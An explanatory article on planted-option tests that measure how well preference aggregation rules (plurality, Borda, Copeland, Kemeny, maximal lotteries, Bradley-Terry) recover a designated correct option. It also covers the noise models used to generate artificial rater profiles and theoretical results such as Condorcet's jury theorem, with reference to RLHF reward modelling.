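# Testing preference aggregation methods for AI training with planted correct options

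## What a planted-option test is

A planted-option test measures how often a rule for combining people's judgments picks the correct option. The tester designates one option as correct, simulates a group of raters, and applies the rule to their reports. The method belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. It is relevant to AI because developers train language models on the judgments of many people, and some rule, chosen deliberately or not, has to turn those judgments into a single target.

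### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes its stages. Raters read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers then use the picks to train a reward model, typically a neural network, that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

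The fitting normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

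Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick a blunt answer over a gentle one. The fit gives the blunt answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. It would give the same lead if all 100 raters thought the blunt answer better and 40 of them picked the gentle one by mistake. The 0.41 estimates a shared opinion if the raters only made mistakes, but if they really disagree, it is a compromise that neither group proposed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that reward modelling becomes a form of preference aggregation once raters inherently disagree.

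Reinforcement learning can then magnify the compromise. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. With β at 10, a lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the blunt answer over the gentle one by about 58. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the blunt one 98% of the time, although preferences were split only 60–40.

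An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks them all. In reward learning, as *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out, each rater compares only a few answers out of an unbounded space, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. The paper splits the task into generalising from the judgments and aggregating them, and argues that RLHF research has concentrated almost exclusively on generalising. A planted-option test in its basic form tests only the aggregation, because the options stay fixed and every rater reports on all of them.

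### Six aggregation rules

Six rules recur in these tests.

- Plurality asks each rater for one favourite. The option that most raters name wins.
- Borda gives an option m − 1 points for each first place among m options, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last. The option with the highest total wins.
- Copeland compares every pair of options by majority and ranks the options by the number of these contests they win. A win by a single rater counts as much as a landslide.
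- Kemeny (or Kemeny-Young) returns the ranking with the least total disagreement with the raters' rankings, where each pair that a rater orders the other way adds one unit of disagreement. The option at the top of that ranking wins.
- Maximal lotteries return a set of probabilities over the options, such that no other set of probabilities beats it by majority on average. A majority winner, meaning an option that beats every other head to head, receives all the probability if one exists; if majorities run in a circle, several options share it.
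- The Bradley-Terry fit gives the options the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable under the formula above. The option with the highest score wins.

These rules can part ways on quite ordinary data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with 21 people who rank four options:

| Raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
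| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality returns A, which 8 raters rank first and the other 13 rank last. Borda returns B, which scores 44 points to C's 38. C beats every other option head to head (13–8 against A, 11–10 against B and 14–7 against D), so Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all return C.

The Bradley-Terry fit agrees with Borda here, because it ranks options in Borda order when the data cover every pair evenly and each option has its own free score. However, Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace split judgments with the majority's label before fitting the model, which changes the implicit rule to Copeland. In the 21-rater profile, this step would change the winner from B to C, though an engineer might well regard it as data cleaning.

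Nothing inside the profile settles whether A, B or C is the right result. Planting an option supplies the missing fact.

### The steps of the test

1. Choose the options. A bare simulation needs only their number, m; a study of reward learning may attach text or numerical features to them.
2. Plant one. The designer can simply name it, or draw a quality for every option and take the highest.
3. Generate the raters' reports from a noise model, a probability distribution that sets how far reports stray from the correct option or ranking. (Noise models are one family of statistical cultures, the general term for probability models that produce artificial profiles.)
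4. Hide the planted option. The rule receives the reports under shuffled labels and nothing else. Without the shuffle, a program that breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered option will look excellent whenever the designer always plants option 1.
5. Run every rule on the same profile.
6. Record whether each rule returned the planted option. Over many profiles, the share of successes is the rule's recovery rate.
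7. Repeat at other noise levels and group sizes. With very little noise almost any sensible rule succeeds, and when noise drowns the signal none can, so the rules separate somewhere in between and a single setting can miss the place.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the data-generating half of this procedure in a small alignment experiment. The experimenters took ten answers to prompts such as "What is your favorite color?" and drew a true reward for each from a normal distribution with variance 1. They added fresh noise of the same size for each of 1,000 rankings, then sampled 10,000 pairwise comparisons from these rankings to train each algorithm. They scored the trained models by win rate against the original model and by how proportionally they reflect the population. They did not measure recovery, but it could be measured by checking whether each model favours the answer with the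 highest true reward.

"Planted option" is a descriptive label. The usual terms in the literature are ground-truth recovery, synthetic ground truth, or epistemic social choice, which *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022) defines as the study of how to recover a ground truth from noisy votes. The older alternative is to judge a rule by axioms, which are fairness properties it should have whatever the outcome. It may be hard for a rule to meet both standards. *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives* (2023) examined rules for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which public projects to fund. Its findings were largely negative. Good recovery is difficult in that setting, certainly when the rule must also meet common normative requirements.

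### A true answer, a majority winner or a welfare optimum

Designers plant three different things, and a rule that does well with one of them can fail with another.

A true answer is correct whatever the raters think, just as a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on what the jury thinks, but raters perceive it with error. *Objective Social Choice* (Pitis and Zhang, 2020) models this by giving every option a true quality. Each rater observes some noisy samples of each option's quality and ranks the options by the averages of those samples. An unlucky draw of samples can mislead most of the group at once. The planted answer may then lose its head-to-head contests, and even the best possible rule will sometimes miss it.

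The profile alone determines whether an option is a majority winner, so the designer builds or selects profiles in which one option beats every other head to head. Given complete rankings, Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries always return such an option, so a score of 100% shows only that the code works. The test is informative for plurality and Borda, which don't always return the majority winner, and for any rule that receives only a sample of the comparisons.

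To plant a welfare optimum, the designer gives every simulated rater a utility for every option and takes the option with the highest average. The rule receives only the rankings or comparisons that follow from those utilities, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the 21 raters from before have utilities on a scale from 0 to 10. The eight who put A first value it at 10 and everything else at 2 or less, while the other thirteen value nothing above 3. A then averages at least 3.8, and no other option can average more than about 2.6. A is therefore the welfare optimum, even though thirteen raters put it last and it loses every head-to-head contest. If every rater's utilities instead fell in equal steps from 3 to 0, the same rankings would make B the optimum.

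Halpern and colleagues explain that no rule can reliably identify the option with the highest average utility from comparison frequencies, even when there are only two options, unless the probability of preferring one option to another is a linear function of the difference in their utility. If a rule rarely recovers a planted option with the highest average utility, this may therefore be due more to the limited information in the comparisons than to a fault in the rule.

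The choice of what to plant depends on which of two views of disagreement one takes, which Pitis and Zhang call collective estimation and collective compromise. On the estimation view, raters are all trying to judge the same thing and their differences are error, while on the compromise view they want different things and their differences are information about what they value. According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF methods build in the estimation view, because they treat human preferences as noisy reflections of a single true reward function.

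On the estimation view, a well-informed rater should count for more than a careless one, and Pitis and Zhang find that rules with such weights beat their unweighted counterparts in simulation. On the compromise view, equal weight is the natural starting point, and giving some raters more needs a moral defence. Adding raters helps estimation because independent errors tend to cancel, so a larger group gets closer to the truth. When the raters' values conflict, a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of the conflict.

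Simulated data do not always show which view the designer had in mind. In the colour experiment, there is presumably no true answer to what someone's favourite colour is. The noise in each ranking could represent a rater's error or, just as well, their personal taste, and the code would be identical. If it represents taste, the differences nearly average out across 1,000 raters, so the colour with the highest true reward is almost certainly the welfare optimum too, unless the top two are nearly level. Some designs deliberately mix the two views. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* simulates Community Notes, a system in which users rate the helpfulness of notes on online content. Each artificial note has a planted quality and an ideological slant, each rater has an ideological position, and the exercise tests whether a model can recover the quality by factoring out ideological agreement.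 A simulation cannot show which mixture resembles real raters, because that is an empirical question about people.

### How to read a recovery rate

With m options, picking at random recovers the planted option in 1/m of profiles. A recovery rate of 0.40 is therefore worse than chance with two options, slightly better than chance with three, and eight times chance with twenty.

Many rules return a set of winners when scores are tied. If a test counts a success whenever the planted option is in that set, a rule that always declares a tie among all m options scores 100%. Giving a credit of 1/k when the planted option is one of k tied winners avoids this and lowers that rule's score to 1/m. Random tie-breaking gives the same result on average. For maximal lotteries, the equivalent credit is the probability that the lottery assigns to the planted option. Studies that use different conventions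 are not directly comparable, particularly with small groups, where ties are common.

A recovery rate is also an estimate from a finite number of profiles. If a rule recovers the planted option at rate p over N independent profiles, the standard error is

sqrt(p(1 − p) / N)

At a rate of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.013 with 1,000 profiles and 0.057 with 50. This puts the true rate roughly between 0.775 and 0.825 with 1,000 profiles, and between 0.69 and 0.91 with 50. N is the number of profiles, not raters, so the standard error with 50 profiles is still about 0.057 even if each profile has 10,000 raters.

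Comparisons between rules can be more precise than this if the rules ran on the same profiles. Suppose one rule reaches 0.80 and another 0.78 over 1,000 profiles. If each rule had separate profiles, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.018, so chance could easily explain the difference. On shared profiles, only those where exactly one rule succeeds contribute to the gap. If the better rule alone succeeds in 30 profiles and the worse rule alone in 10, the standard error falls to about 0.006, and a difference of 0.02 is hard to attribute to chance. Readers can't make this calculation when a paper reports only the two rates.

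A success count also counts every miss the same, whether the rule picked a close second or the worst option. Pitis and Zhang instead compare rules by regret, which is the true quality of the best option minus that of the option the rule picked. When two options are nearly equal in quality, a rule may have a mediocre recovery rate but almost no regret.

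## How artificial preference profiles are generated

The third step of the test, generating the raters' reports, needs a probability model for whole rankings. Two common models, Mallows and Plackett-Luce, start from a correct order and add error, so the planted option is the top one in that order. Impartial culture, the urn model, and the Euclidean and single-peaked models describe how people might disagree but contain no correct option, so the designer has to define "correct" separately. A mixture of several groups can be built with or without a correct option.

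### The Mallows model

In the Mallows model, which dates from 1957, the designer fixes a true ranking and a dispersion parameter φ (phi) between 0 and 1. Each rater then draws a ranking independently, with probability

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z

Here d is the swap distance from the true ranking (the number of pairs ordered differently, as in Kemeny), and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. At φ = 0 all raters report the true ranking, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely.

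With three options, a true ranking of A, B, C and φ at 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Ranking | Swap distance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.048 |

A rater gets the whole order right 38% of the time and puts the planted option, A, first 57% of the time.

A rater correctly orders two options that are neighbours in the true ranking, such as A and B, with probability 1/(1 + φ), which is 0.71 at φ = 0.4 and 0.56 at φ = 0.8. This is because swapping A and B in any ranking changes d by exactly 1. Every other option belongs either above both or below both, so the swap doesn't change the number of errors involving other options. All rankings therefore form pairs that differ only by this swap, and in each pair the ranking with A and B in the wrong order is φ times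 as likely as the other. With 101 raters, the majority almost always orders A and B correctly at φ = 0.4, but only about 87% of the time at φ = 0.8. Raters are more likely to order two options correctly if they are further apart in the true ranking. At φ = 0.8, a rater puts the best option above the third-best with probability 0.59 and above the tenth-best with probability 0.81.

A program can't practically list every ranking when there are many options (ten options have 3.6 million), so it builds each ranking it needs by inserting options one at a time. It takes the options in their true order and places each new one at the bottom of the list so far with weight 1, one place higher with weight φ, two places higher with φ², and so on. This produces rankings with exactly the Mallows probabilities.

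The model assumes that raters are equally competent and that their errors are independent. It also makes every pair of adjacent options in the ranking equally hard to tell apart, so no option can clearly stand out. For example, the best option is as hard to distinguish from the second-best as the 49th is from the 50th.

### Why a fixed φ means different things at different sizes

Experimenters often keep φ fixed and vary the number of options, on the apparent assumption that the amount of disagreement stays the same. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, explain why it does not. The expected swap distance between a rater's ranking and the true one, with m options, is

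E[d] = mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), summing over i from 1 to m

At φ = 0.5, this gives 2.5 misordered pairs with five options and about 97 with a hundred. The share of misordered pairs falls from 25% to 2%, because five options form only 10 pairs while a hundred form 4,950. At a fixed φ, options are rarely more than a few places from their correct positions, so the number of misordered pairs grows roughly in proportion to m, while the total number of pairs grows with m².

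The proposed remedy is a normalised parameter, norm-φ, defined by

E[d] = norm-φ × m(m − 1)/4

A completely random ranking gets half of all pairs wrong on average, or m(m − 1)/4 pairs. Norm-φ therefore runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for pure noise, whatever the number of options. At φ = 0.5, norm-φ is 0.50 with five options and 0.04 with a hundred.

Keeping φ fixed as options are added makes the larger test far easier than it looks, although the planted option does not become easier to find. At φ = 0.5, a rater puts it first with probability 0.52 when there are five options and 0.50 when there are a hundred. In simulations by Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, the share of profiles in which it wins under plurality stayed roughly constant as they added options, and the same seemed to hold for Borda. The chance of finding it by guessing, however, drops from 0.20 to 0.01. A rule that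 recovers the planted option as often with a hundred options as with five therefore seems to work against about 25 times as many rivals, but almost all the new ones are too weak to compete. Keeping norm-φ at 0.50 with a hundred options requires a φ of about 0.946. Only about 5% of raters then put the planted option first, which makes the test much harder.

The two ways of scaling up make different assumptions about the extra options. With φ fixed, each new option is worse than all the existing ones. With norm-φ fixed, it is closer to an option of random quality, and the other options become closer together in quality. Extra answers sampled from the same language model would presumably be of random quality, which favours norm-φ. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy also found that norm-φ better describes real data from weekly American football rankings, Spotify charts and Tour de France stages.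 In the Spotify data, the best estimate of φ was about 0.6 for charts with 50 to 60 songs and 0.8 for charts with 160, although the level of disagreement was about the same. They mention possible exceptions, such as published lists of the best smartphones, where a longer list probably just adds worse phones.

Keeping φ fixed as the number of options changes can also distort comparisons between methods. Busa-Fekete and colleagues ran an algorithm against a baseline at the same four values of φ, first with 10 options and then with 20, and concluded that the algorithm's advantage was greater with 20. The algorithm may scale better, but the profiles with 20 options also contained less disagreement, and the algorithm had already done best where disagreement was low.

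With a hundred options, four-fifths of the φ values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 still produce raters who nearly agree, because norm-φ is only about 0.15 even at φ = 0.8.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model gives each option a positive strength, and the planted option has the highest. A rater fills first place by drawing an option with probability proportional to its strength, then fills each later place in the same way from the options that remain. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, a rater ranks them A, B, C with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38.

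In the Plackett-Luce model, the chance that a rater puts option a above option b is a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the strengths as scores, so a simulation that generates Plackett-Luce rankings and then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model tests the fit on data that satisfy its assumption. An equivalent way to generate the rankings is to add independent Gumbel noise to each option's score and sort the results. The colour experiment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses the same basic construction, adding noise to true rewards and ranking the answers by the totals.

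Unlike Mallows, this model lets the designer choose the gaps between options freely, so there can be a standout favourite or a group of near-equals. However, it handles similar options unrealistically. Suppose the designer adds a near copy of A, also with strength 4. The chance that a rater's favourite is B then drops from 2/7 to 2/11. Among real people, the copy would probably take its support mainly from A and leave B's almost unchanged. This matters when the options are model outputs, because language models often produce several answers to a prompt that differ only in wording.

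### Models with no correct option

**Impartial culture** draws each rater's ranking independently, with every ranking equally likely. It has no parameters and is identical to Mallows at φ = 1. If the designer names one of the m options as correct anyway, any rule that treats the options alike recovers it in 1/m of profiles. A markedly higher rate means that information about the planted option is leaking through labels or tie-breaking, so impartial culture is a useful check on the software. The designer can also plant a majority winner by discarding profiles that lack one. With three options and three raters, this removes 12 of the 216 equally likely profiles.

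**The urn model** makes raters more likely to repeat rankings that earlier raters reported. An urn starts with one copy of each of the m! possible rankings. Each rater draws a ranking, reports it, and returns it with α × m! more copies, where α is the contagion parameter. With three options and α = 0.5, the second rater repeats the first one's ranking with probability 4/9, compared with 1/6 under impartial culture. Large groups of identical rankings form, but chance alone determines which rankings become common, so agreement is not evidence of correctness.

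A designer can plant a correct answer in an urn model by initially filling the urn with rankings in Mallows proportions instead of one copy of each. Each rater alone is then exactly as accurate as in the ordinary Mallows model, but the raters' errors are no longer independent, so adding raters helps much less. This method would be a reasonable way to simulate raters who have read the same guidelines or websites.

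**Euclidean models** place raters and options as points in a space, usually at random in a line segment, square or cube. Each rater ranks the options from nearest to farthest. The main parameters are the number of dimensions and the distribution of the points. Raters disagree because their positions differ, not because they make mistakes.

To plant a welfare optimum in a Euclidean profile, the designer needs a formula that converts distance into utility, and the choice of formula can change which option is optimal. Suppose two raters stand at 0 on a line and one at 1, with one option at 0 and another at 0.4. The option at 0 wins the majority vote 2–1. It is also the welfare optimum if utility falls in proportion to distance, because its average distance from the raters is 0.33, against 0.47 for the other option. If utility falls with the square of distance, the average squared distances are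 0.33 and 0.23, so the option at 0.4 is the optimum. The rankings are the same under both formulas, as with the 21 raters earlier. To plant a true answer instead, the designer can mark a point as the truth, scatter the raters around it and count the nearest option as correct.

**Single-peaked models** arrange the options along an axis, such as answers from shortest to longest. Each rater has a favourite and always prefers the nearer of two options on the same side of it. There are two standard recipes. In Conitzer's, the favourite is equally likely to be any option, and a coin flip then decides at each step whether the next-ranked option comes from the left or the right of those already ranked. Walsh's recipe makes all single-peaked rankings equally likely. With five options, each option is the favourite 20% of the time under Conitzer's recipe, whereas under Walsh's the middle option is the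 favourite 37.5% of the time and the leftmost 6%.

With an odd number of raters, a single-peaked profile always has a majority winner, which is the favourite of the median rater when raters are ordered by their favourites along the axis. The designer can plant this option without discarding any profiles. However, both recipes are symmetric, so in a large group the planted option is nearly always the one in the middle of the axis. To test other cases, the designer has to shift the distribution of favourites to one side.

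### Mixtures of groups

A mixture divides the raters into groups and gives each group its own model. The designer chooses the number of groups, the share of raters in each, and the settings of each model. A common version uses several Mallows models with different central rankings. Each group then has its own correct ranking, but the population as a whole has none unless the designer declares one group right.

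Suppose 60% of raters follow a Mallows model centred on A, B, C and 40% follow one centred on C, B, A, both with φ at 0.5. In a large population, A is the majority winner, beating B by 53% to 47% and C by 55% to 45%. Now suppose every rater gets a utility of 10 from their first choice, 9 from their second and 0 from their last. B then averages 6.71 and A only 6.57, because fewer raters rank B last than rank A last. A rule that always returns A therefore has a recovery rate near 100% if the designer planted the majority winner, and near 0% if the designer planted the welfare optimum.

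The problem with a fixed φ is worse in mixtures. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy note that the groups separate more clearly as the number of options grows. An experimenter who means only to add options therefore also makes the population more divided.

### What researchers use in practice

*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 163 papers with voting experiments, published at three large AI conferences between 2009 and 2023. Of the 130 that used rankings, 62.3% used only synthetic data and 13.8% used only real data. Of the same 130, 16.2% relied on impartial culture alone, which the survey calls highly unrealistic. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the ranking papers used a single data source.

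| Model | Share of the 130 ranking papers | Usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 54.6% | None needed |
| Mallows | 28.5% | Several evenly spaced values of φ, or one such as 0.5 or 0.8 |
| Euclidean | 20% | Most often two dimensions, then one |
| Urn | 15.3% | α from 0.05 to 1, or 10/m! |
| Single-peaked | 9.2% | Walsh's or Conitzer's recipe |

Boehmer and colleagues report that studies seeking a ground truth use impartial culture even more than other studies do, and seldom use Mallows, which would be the natural choice. These studies typically have at most 50 raters and more options than raters, as when a few experts or search engines rank many items. The finding is awkward for planted-option testing because impartial culture contains no truth to recover. An experiment based on it can measure how fast an algorithm runs or how often two rules agree, but not how often either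 rule is right. However, the category is loose. Boehmer and colleagues defined it partly by profile size, and some of the papers in it may not have been meant to measure recovery.

The authors accept impartial culture as a common benchmark, since every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution, but they strongly encourage using other models alongside it. For rankings, they suggest real data, Euclidean models with more than a couple of dimensions, Mallows with norm-φ, and urn models with low contagion. They also recommend running both methods for generating single-peaked preferences, because their results often differ.

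### The map of elections

Much of this advice comes from the "map of elections", a method Szufa and colleagues use to show which artificial profiles resemble each other and which resemble real ones. Each profile is a point, and similar profiles lie close together.

1. For each profile, compute a table with the share of raters who put each option in each position.
2. Compare two profiles by matching up their options as favourably as possible and measuring how much of each option's share must move, and how many positions it must travel, to turn one table into the other.
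3. Place all the profiles on a plane so that the distances on the page approximate these measured distances.

Four extreme profiles serve as reference points. In *identity*, all raters give the same ranking. In *uniformity*, all possible rankings are equally common. In *antagonism*, half the raters hold one ranking and half hold its reverse. In *stratification*, raters agree only on which half of the options is better. Identity and uniformity are the farthest apart. If the distance between them is 1, antagonism is about 3/4 from identity and 1/2 from uniformity.

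Impartial culture profiles occupy only a small area of the map next to uniformity, so an experiment that uses only these profiles covers very little of the map. Mallows and urn profiles each form a path from uniformity to identity as their parameters change. Conitzer's single-peaked profiles lie among the one-dimensional Euclidean ones, while Walsh's lie near some of the Mallows profiles.

Szufa and colleagues also placed 165 real profiles on the map, drawn from eleven datasets of political elections, sports results and surveys. The profiles occupied a limited part of it. All but several of the sports profiles were closer to uniformity than to identity, and few profiles of any kind were near antagonism. The Mallows path passed through the same area. The best-fitting norm-φ was 0.75 for political elections, 0.73 for surveys and 0.53 for sports. Szufa and colleagues therefore recommend values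 between 0.7 and 0.8 for profiles that resemble typical real ones, and a spread from 0.5 to 0.8 to cover the full range.

Mallows profiles fit the real data only approximately. Even at the best setting, their average distance from the political elections was 0.15 of the distance from identity to uniformity, and for sports it was 0.27. The team also had to cut each profile to its ten highest-ranked options and fill in incomplete rankings, mostly by borrowing from other raters with the same top choices. In a survey about cities, people had ranked only their six favourites and the procedure filled in the rest at random, which partly explains why the result looked like impartial culture.

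The tables also omit information needed to test some aggregation rules. They record how often each option takes each position, which is enough to calculate plurality and Borda scores but not the results of head-to-head contests. Three raters with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B produce the same table as six raters who hold all six possible rankings. Yet majorities of the three raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, while every contest among the six is a tie. The map puts both profiles at the same point, so a generator can look realistic on the map and still produce unrealistic input for Copeland or maximal lotteries, which use head-to-head results.

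Norm-φ has a similar limitation, because it sets the amount of disagreement but not its structure. Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, show that a common index of agreement, the average margin in head-to-head contests, is zero for both uniformity and antagonism. They distinguish the two by measuring how much better two central rankings summarise the raters than one does. The resulting polarisation index is 1 for antagonism, where two rankings match every rater exactly, but only 0.23 for uniformity with eight options. An experimenter who matches a single Mallows model to a polarised group can therefore reproduce the level of disagreement while replacing two opposed camps with one population whose rankings vary at random.

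*Drawing a Map of Elections* could compare only profiles with complete rankings and the same number of options. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) removes both restrictions and maps a larger part of Preflib, a public library of preference data. Most of the real profiles fell between Euclidean profiles with 2 to 10 dimensions, Mallows profiles with norm-φ from 0.2 to 0.7, and urn profiles with α from 0.2 to 0.5. That Mallows range extends much lower than the earlier recommendation, though the two papers use different data and different distances. The 2026 paper also disputes an earlier claim that urn profiles are unrealistic, and it identifies a region of the map that contains many real profiles but none generated by its artificial models.

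A generator can be learned from real ballots. *An autocomplete model for elections* (2026) counts how often each candidate directly follows each of the others on the ballots of a real election, then generates new ballots as a random walk through those frequencies. For m candidates, the model stores m² + m numbers. In many of the paper's tests, including completing partial ballots and preserving the winners under the single transferable vote, these counts worked better than head-to-head results or position counts. Such a generator reproduces how people vote, but it contains no correct option. A tester who wants to plant one still has to invent the utilities or the true answer, and realistic ballots do not make those inventions realistic.

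## What theory says about recovery

For simple noise models, a designer can calculate a recovery rate before running any simulation. The oldest result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes two options, one of them correct, and an odd number of raters who each independently pick the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is right at least as often as a single rater, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of raters grows.

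If three raters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five raters this rises to 68.3%, and with 101 to about 98%.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the theorem by adding raters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing n raters are split by a single vote. They rescue a wrong majority if both are right, and they overturn a correct one if both are wrong. The net gain in accuracy is

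(2p − 1) × C(n, (n+1)/2) × (p(1 − p))^((n+1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. For n = 3 and p = 0.6, the gain is 0.2 × 3 × 0.0576, or about 0.035, which takes 64.8% to 68.3%. The sign depends only on 2p − 1. If p is below one half, every extra pair of raters makes the majority worse, so three raters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

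### More than two options

With more than two options, plurality voting can select the correct one even when raters are wrong most of the time. Each rater only needs to be more likely to name the correct option than any other single option, because vote shares approach these probabilities as the group grows. If raters name the correct option with probability 0.40 and the two wrong options with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, plurality selects the correct one about 70% of the time with 100 raters and 97% of the time with 1,000.

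A similar argument covers rules based on head-to-head contests. If each rater is more likely than not to rank the planted option above any given rival, each of its contests works like a jury choosing between two options. With enough raters, the planted option almost certainly wins all its contests, and Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries then select it.

Whether these conditions hold depends partly on how raters turn what they know into a report. *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives* (Chierichetti and Kleinberg, 2011) illustrates this with urns. Suppose eleven urns each hold ten red or blue marbles, with no blue marbles in the first urn, one in the second, and so on up to ten. One urn stands on a table. Each rater privately draws a marble from it, puts it back and votes on which urn it is. If everyone votes for the urn that best fits their marble, all the votes go to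 the all-red and all-blue urns, so no number of raters can identify any of the nine mixed urns.

Raters can fix this by choosing their votes at random with carefully tuned probabilities, sometimes voting against the evidence of their own marble, so that the correct urn gets the most votes on average. However, its lead over the neighbouring urns is tiny, and the votes are spread over many urns. Chierichetti and Kleinberg prove that the number of raters required grows with the fifth power of the number of urns, and that no other voting strategy avoids this under plurality. Doubling the number of urns therefore requires about 32 times as many raters. If each rater can instead divide one vote among all the urns, the number of raters grows only with the square, so doubling the urns requires about four times as many. Plurality can thus score low in a planted-option test because each ballot carries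 so little information.

### Shared errors

Independence matters more than any other assumption in the jury theorem. Suppose that in 30% of profiles all the raters copy one signal, perhaps because they all consulted the same website, and that this signal is right 60% of the time. In the other 70% they judge independently, again with 60% accuracy. A single rater is still right 60% of the time, but the recovery rate cannot exceed

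0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.88

however many raters the designer adds. With 101 raters it is already about 0.87. The limit applies to every aggregation rule, because when all the raters copy one signal, their reports contain no more information than a single report.

Raters can also influence each other more gradually. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, analyse a group in which some members never change their answer, while the others keep copying randomly chosen members. After a long time, the majority of the copiers decides. If three members are fixed on the correct answer and two on the wrong one, each copier is right 60% of the time. As the number of copiers grows, the accuracy of their majority approaches the probability that a beta-distributed variable, with the two numbers of fixed members as its parameters, exceeds one half. For three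 and two, this is 0.6875, so an unlimited number of copiers is barely more accurate than five equally accurate independent raters. With 30 and 20 fixed members, the limit is about 0.92, because random swings in opinion have less effect when more members are fixed.

Braha and de Aguiar prove that the limit is always better than a single rater if the fixed members lean towards the correct answer. Copying therefore leaves the majority useful, but it can remove most of the benefit of a large group. The noise models described so far mostly assume independent errors, so a recovery rate close to 100% with many raters may simply reflect that assumption. How often real raters err together has to be measured.

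### Rules as maximum likelihood estimators

The jury theorem describes how often a given rule is right. One can also start with a noise model and derive the best rule for it. A maximum likelihood estimator returns the answer that makes the observed reports most probable. If the designer plants each option equally often, the rule that returns the most likely correct option has the highest recovery rate of any rule under that noise model.

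In the simplest case, independent raters of known but unequal accuracy choose between two options. The best rule is then a weighted majority in which a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and a rater with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters but not six.

For rankings, Grossi presents two results, one from Peyton Young (1988) and one from Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2005). Young's result concerns the Kemeny rule. Suppose each rater orders each pair of options correctly with probability p > 1/2, independently of the other pairs. Each pair that a rater puts in the wrong order then multiplies the probability of the whole profile by (1 − p)/p. The most probable true ranking is therefore the one with the least total disagreement, which is the definition of Kemeny's ranking.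 Young's derivation allows circular reports, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which independent judgments can produce. The Mallows model excludes them but leads to the same rule, with φ in place of (1 − p)/p.

Conitzer and Sandholm's result gives Borda a similar justification. In their noise model, a rater ranks the correct option kth out of m with probability proportional to 2^(m − k), and the order of the other options gives no information about which option is correct. With three options, the correct one comes first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. If x is the correct option, the probability of the profile is proportional to 2 raised to x's Borda points, so the option with the most points is the most likely to be correct.

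These two noise models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same profile. Suppose 100 raters report these rankings:

| Raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, C |
| 45 | B, C, A |

Which option is most likely to be correct depends on the noise model. Suppose 55 raters rank the options A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A is the majority winner because it beats both B and C by 55 to 45. Kemeny also picks A, since the ranking A, B, C has 90 pairwise disagreements with the raters and the best ranking with B on top has 100. Under the Mallows model with φ at 0.5, A is the best option with a probability of about 99.9%. Borda picks B, with 145 points to A's 110. Under Conitzer and Sandholm's noise model, B is 2^35 (about 34 billion) times as likely as A to be correct.

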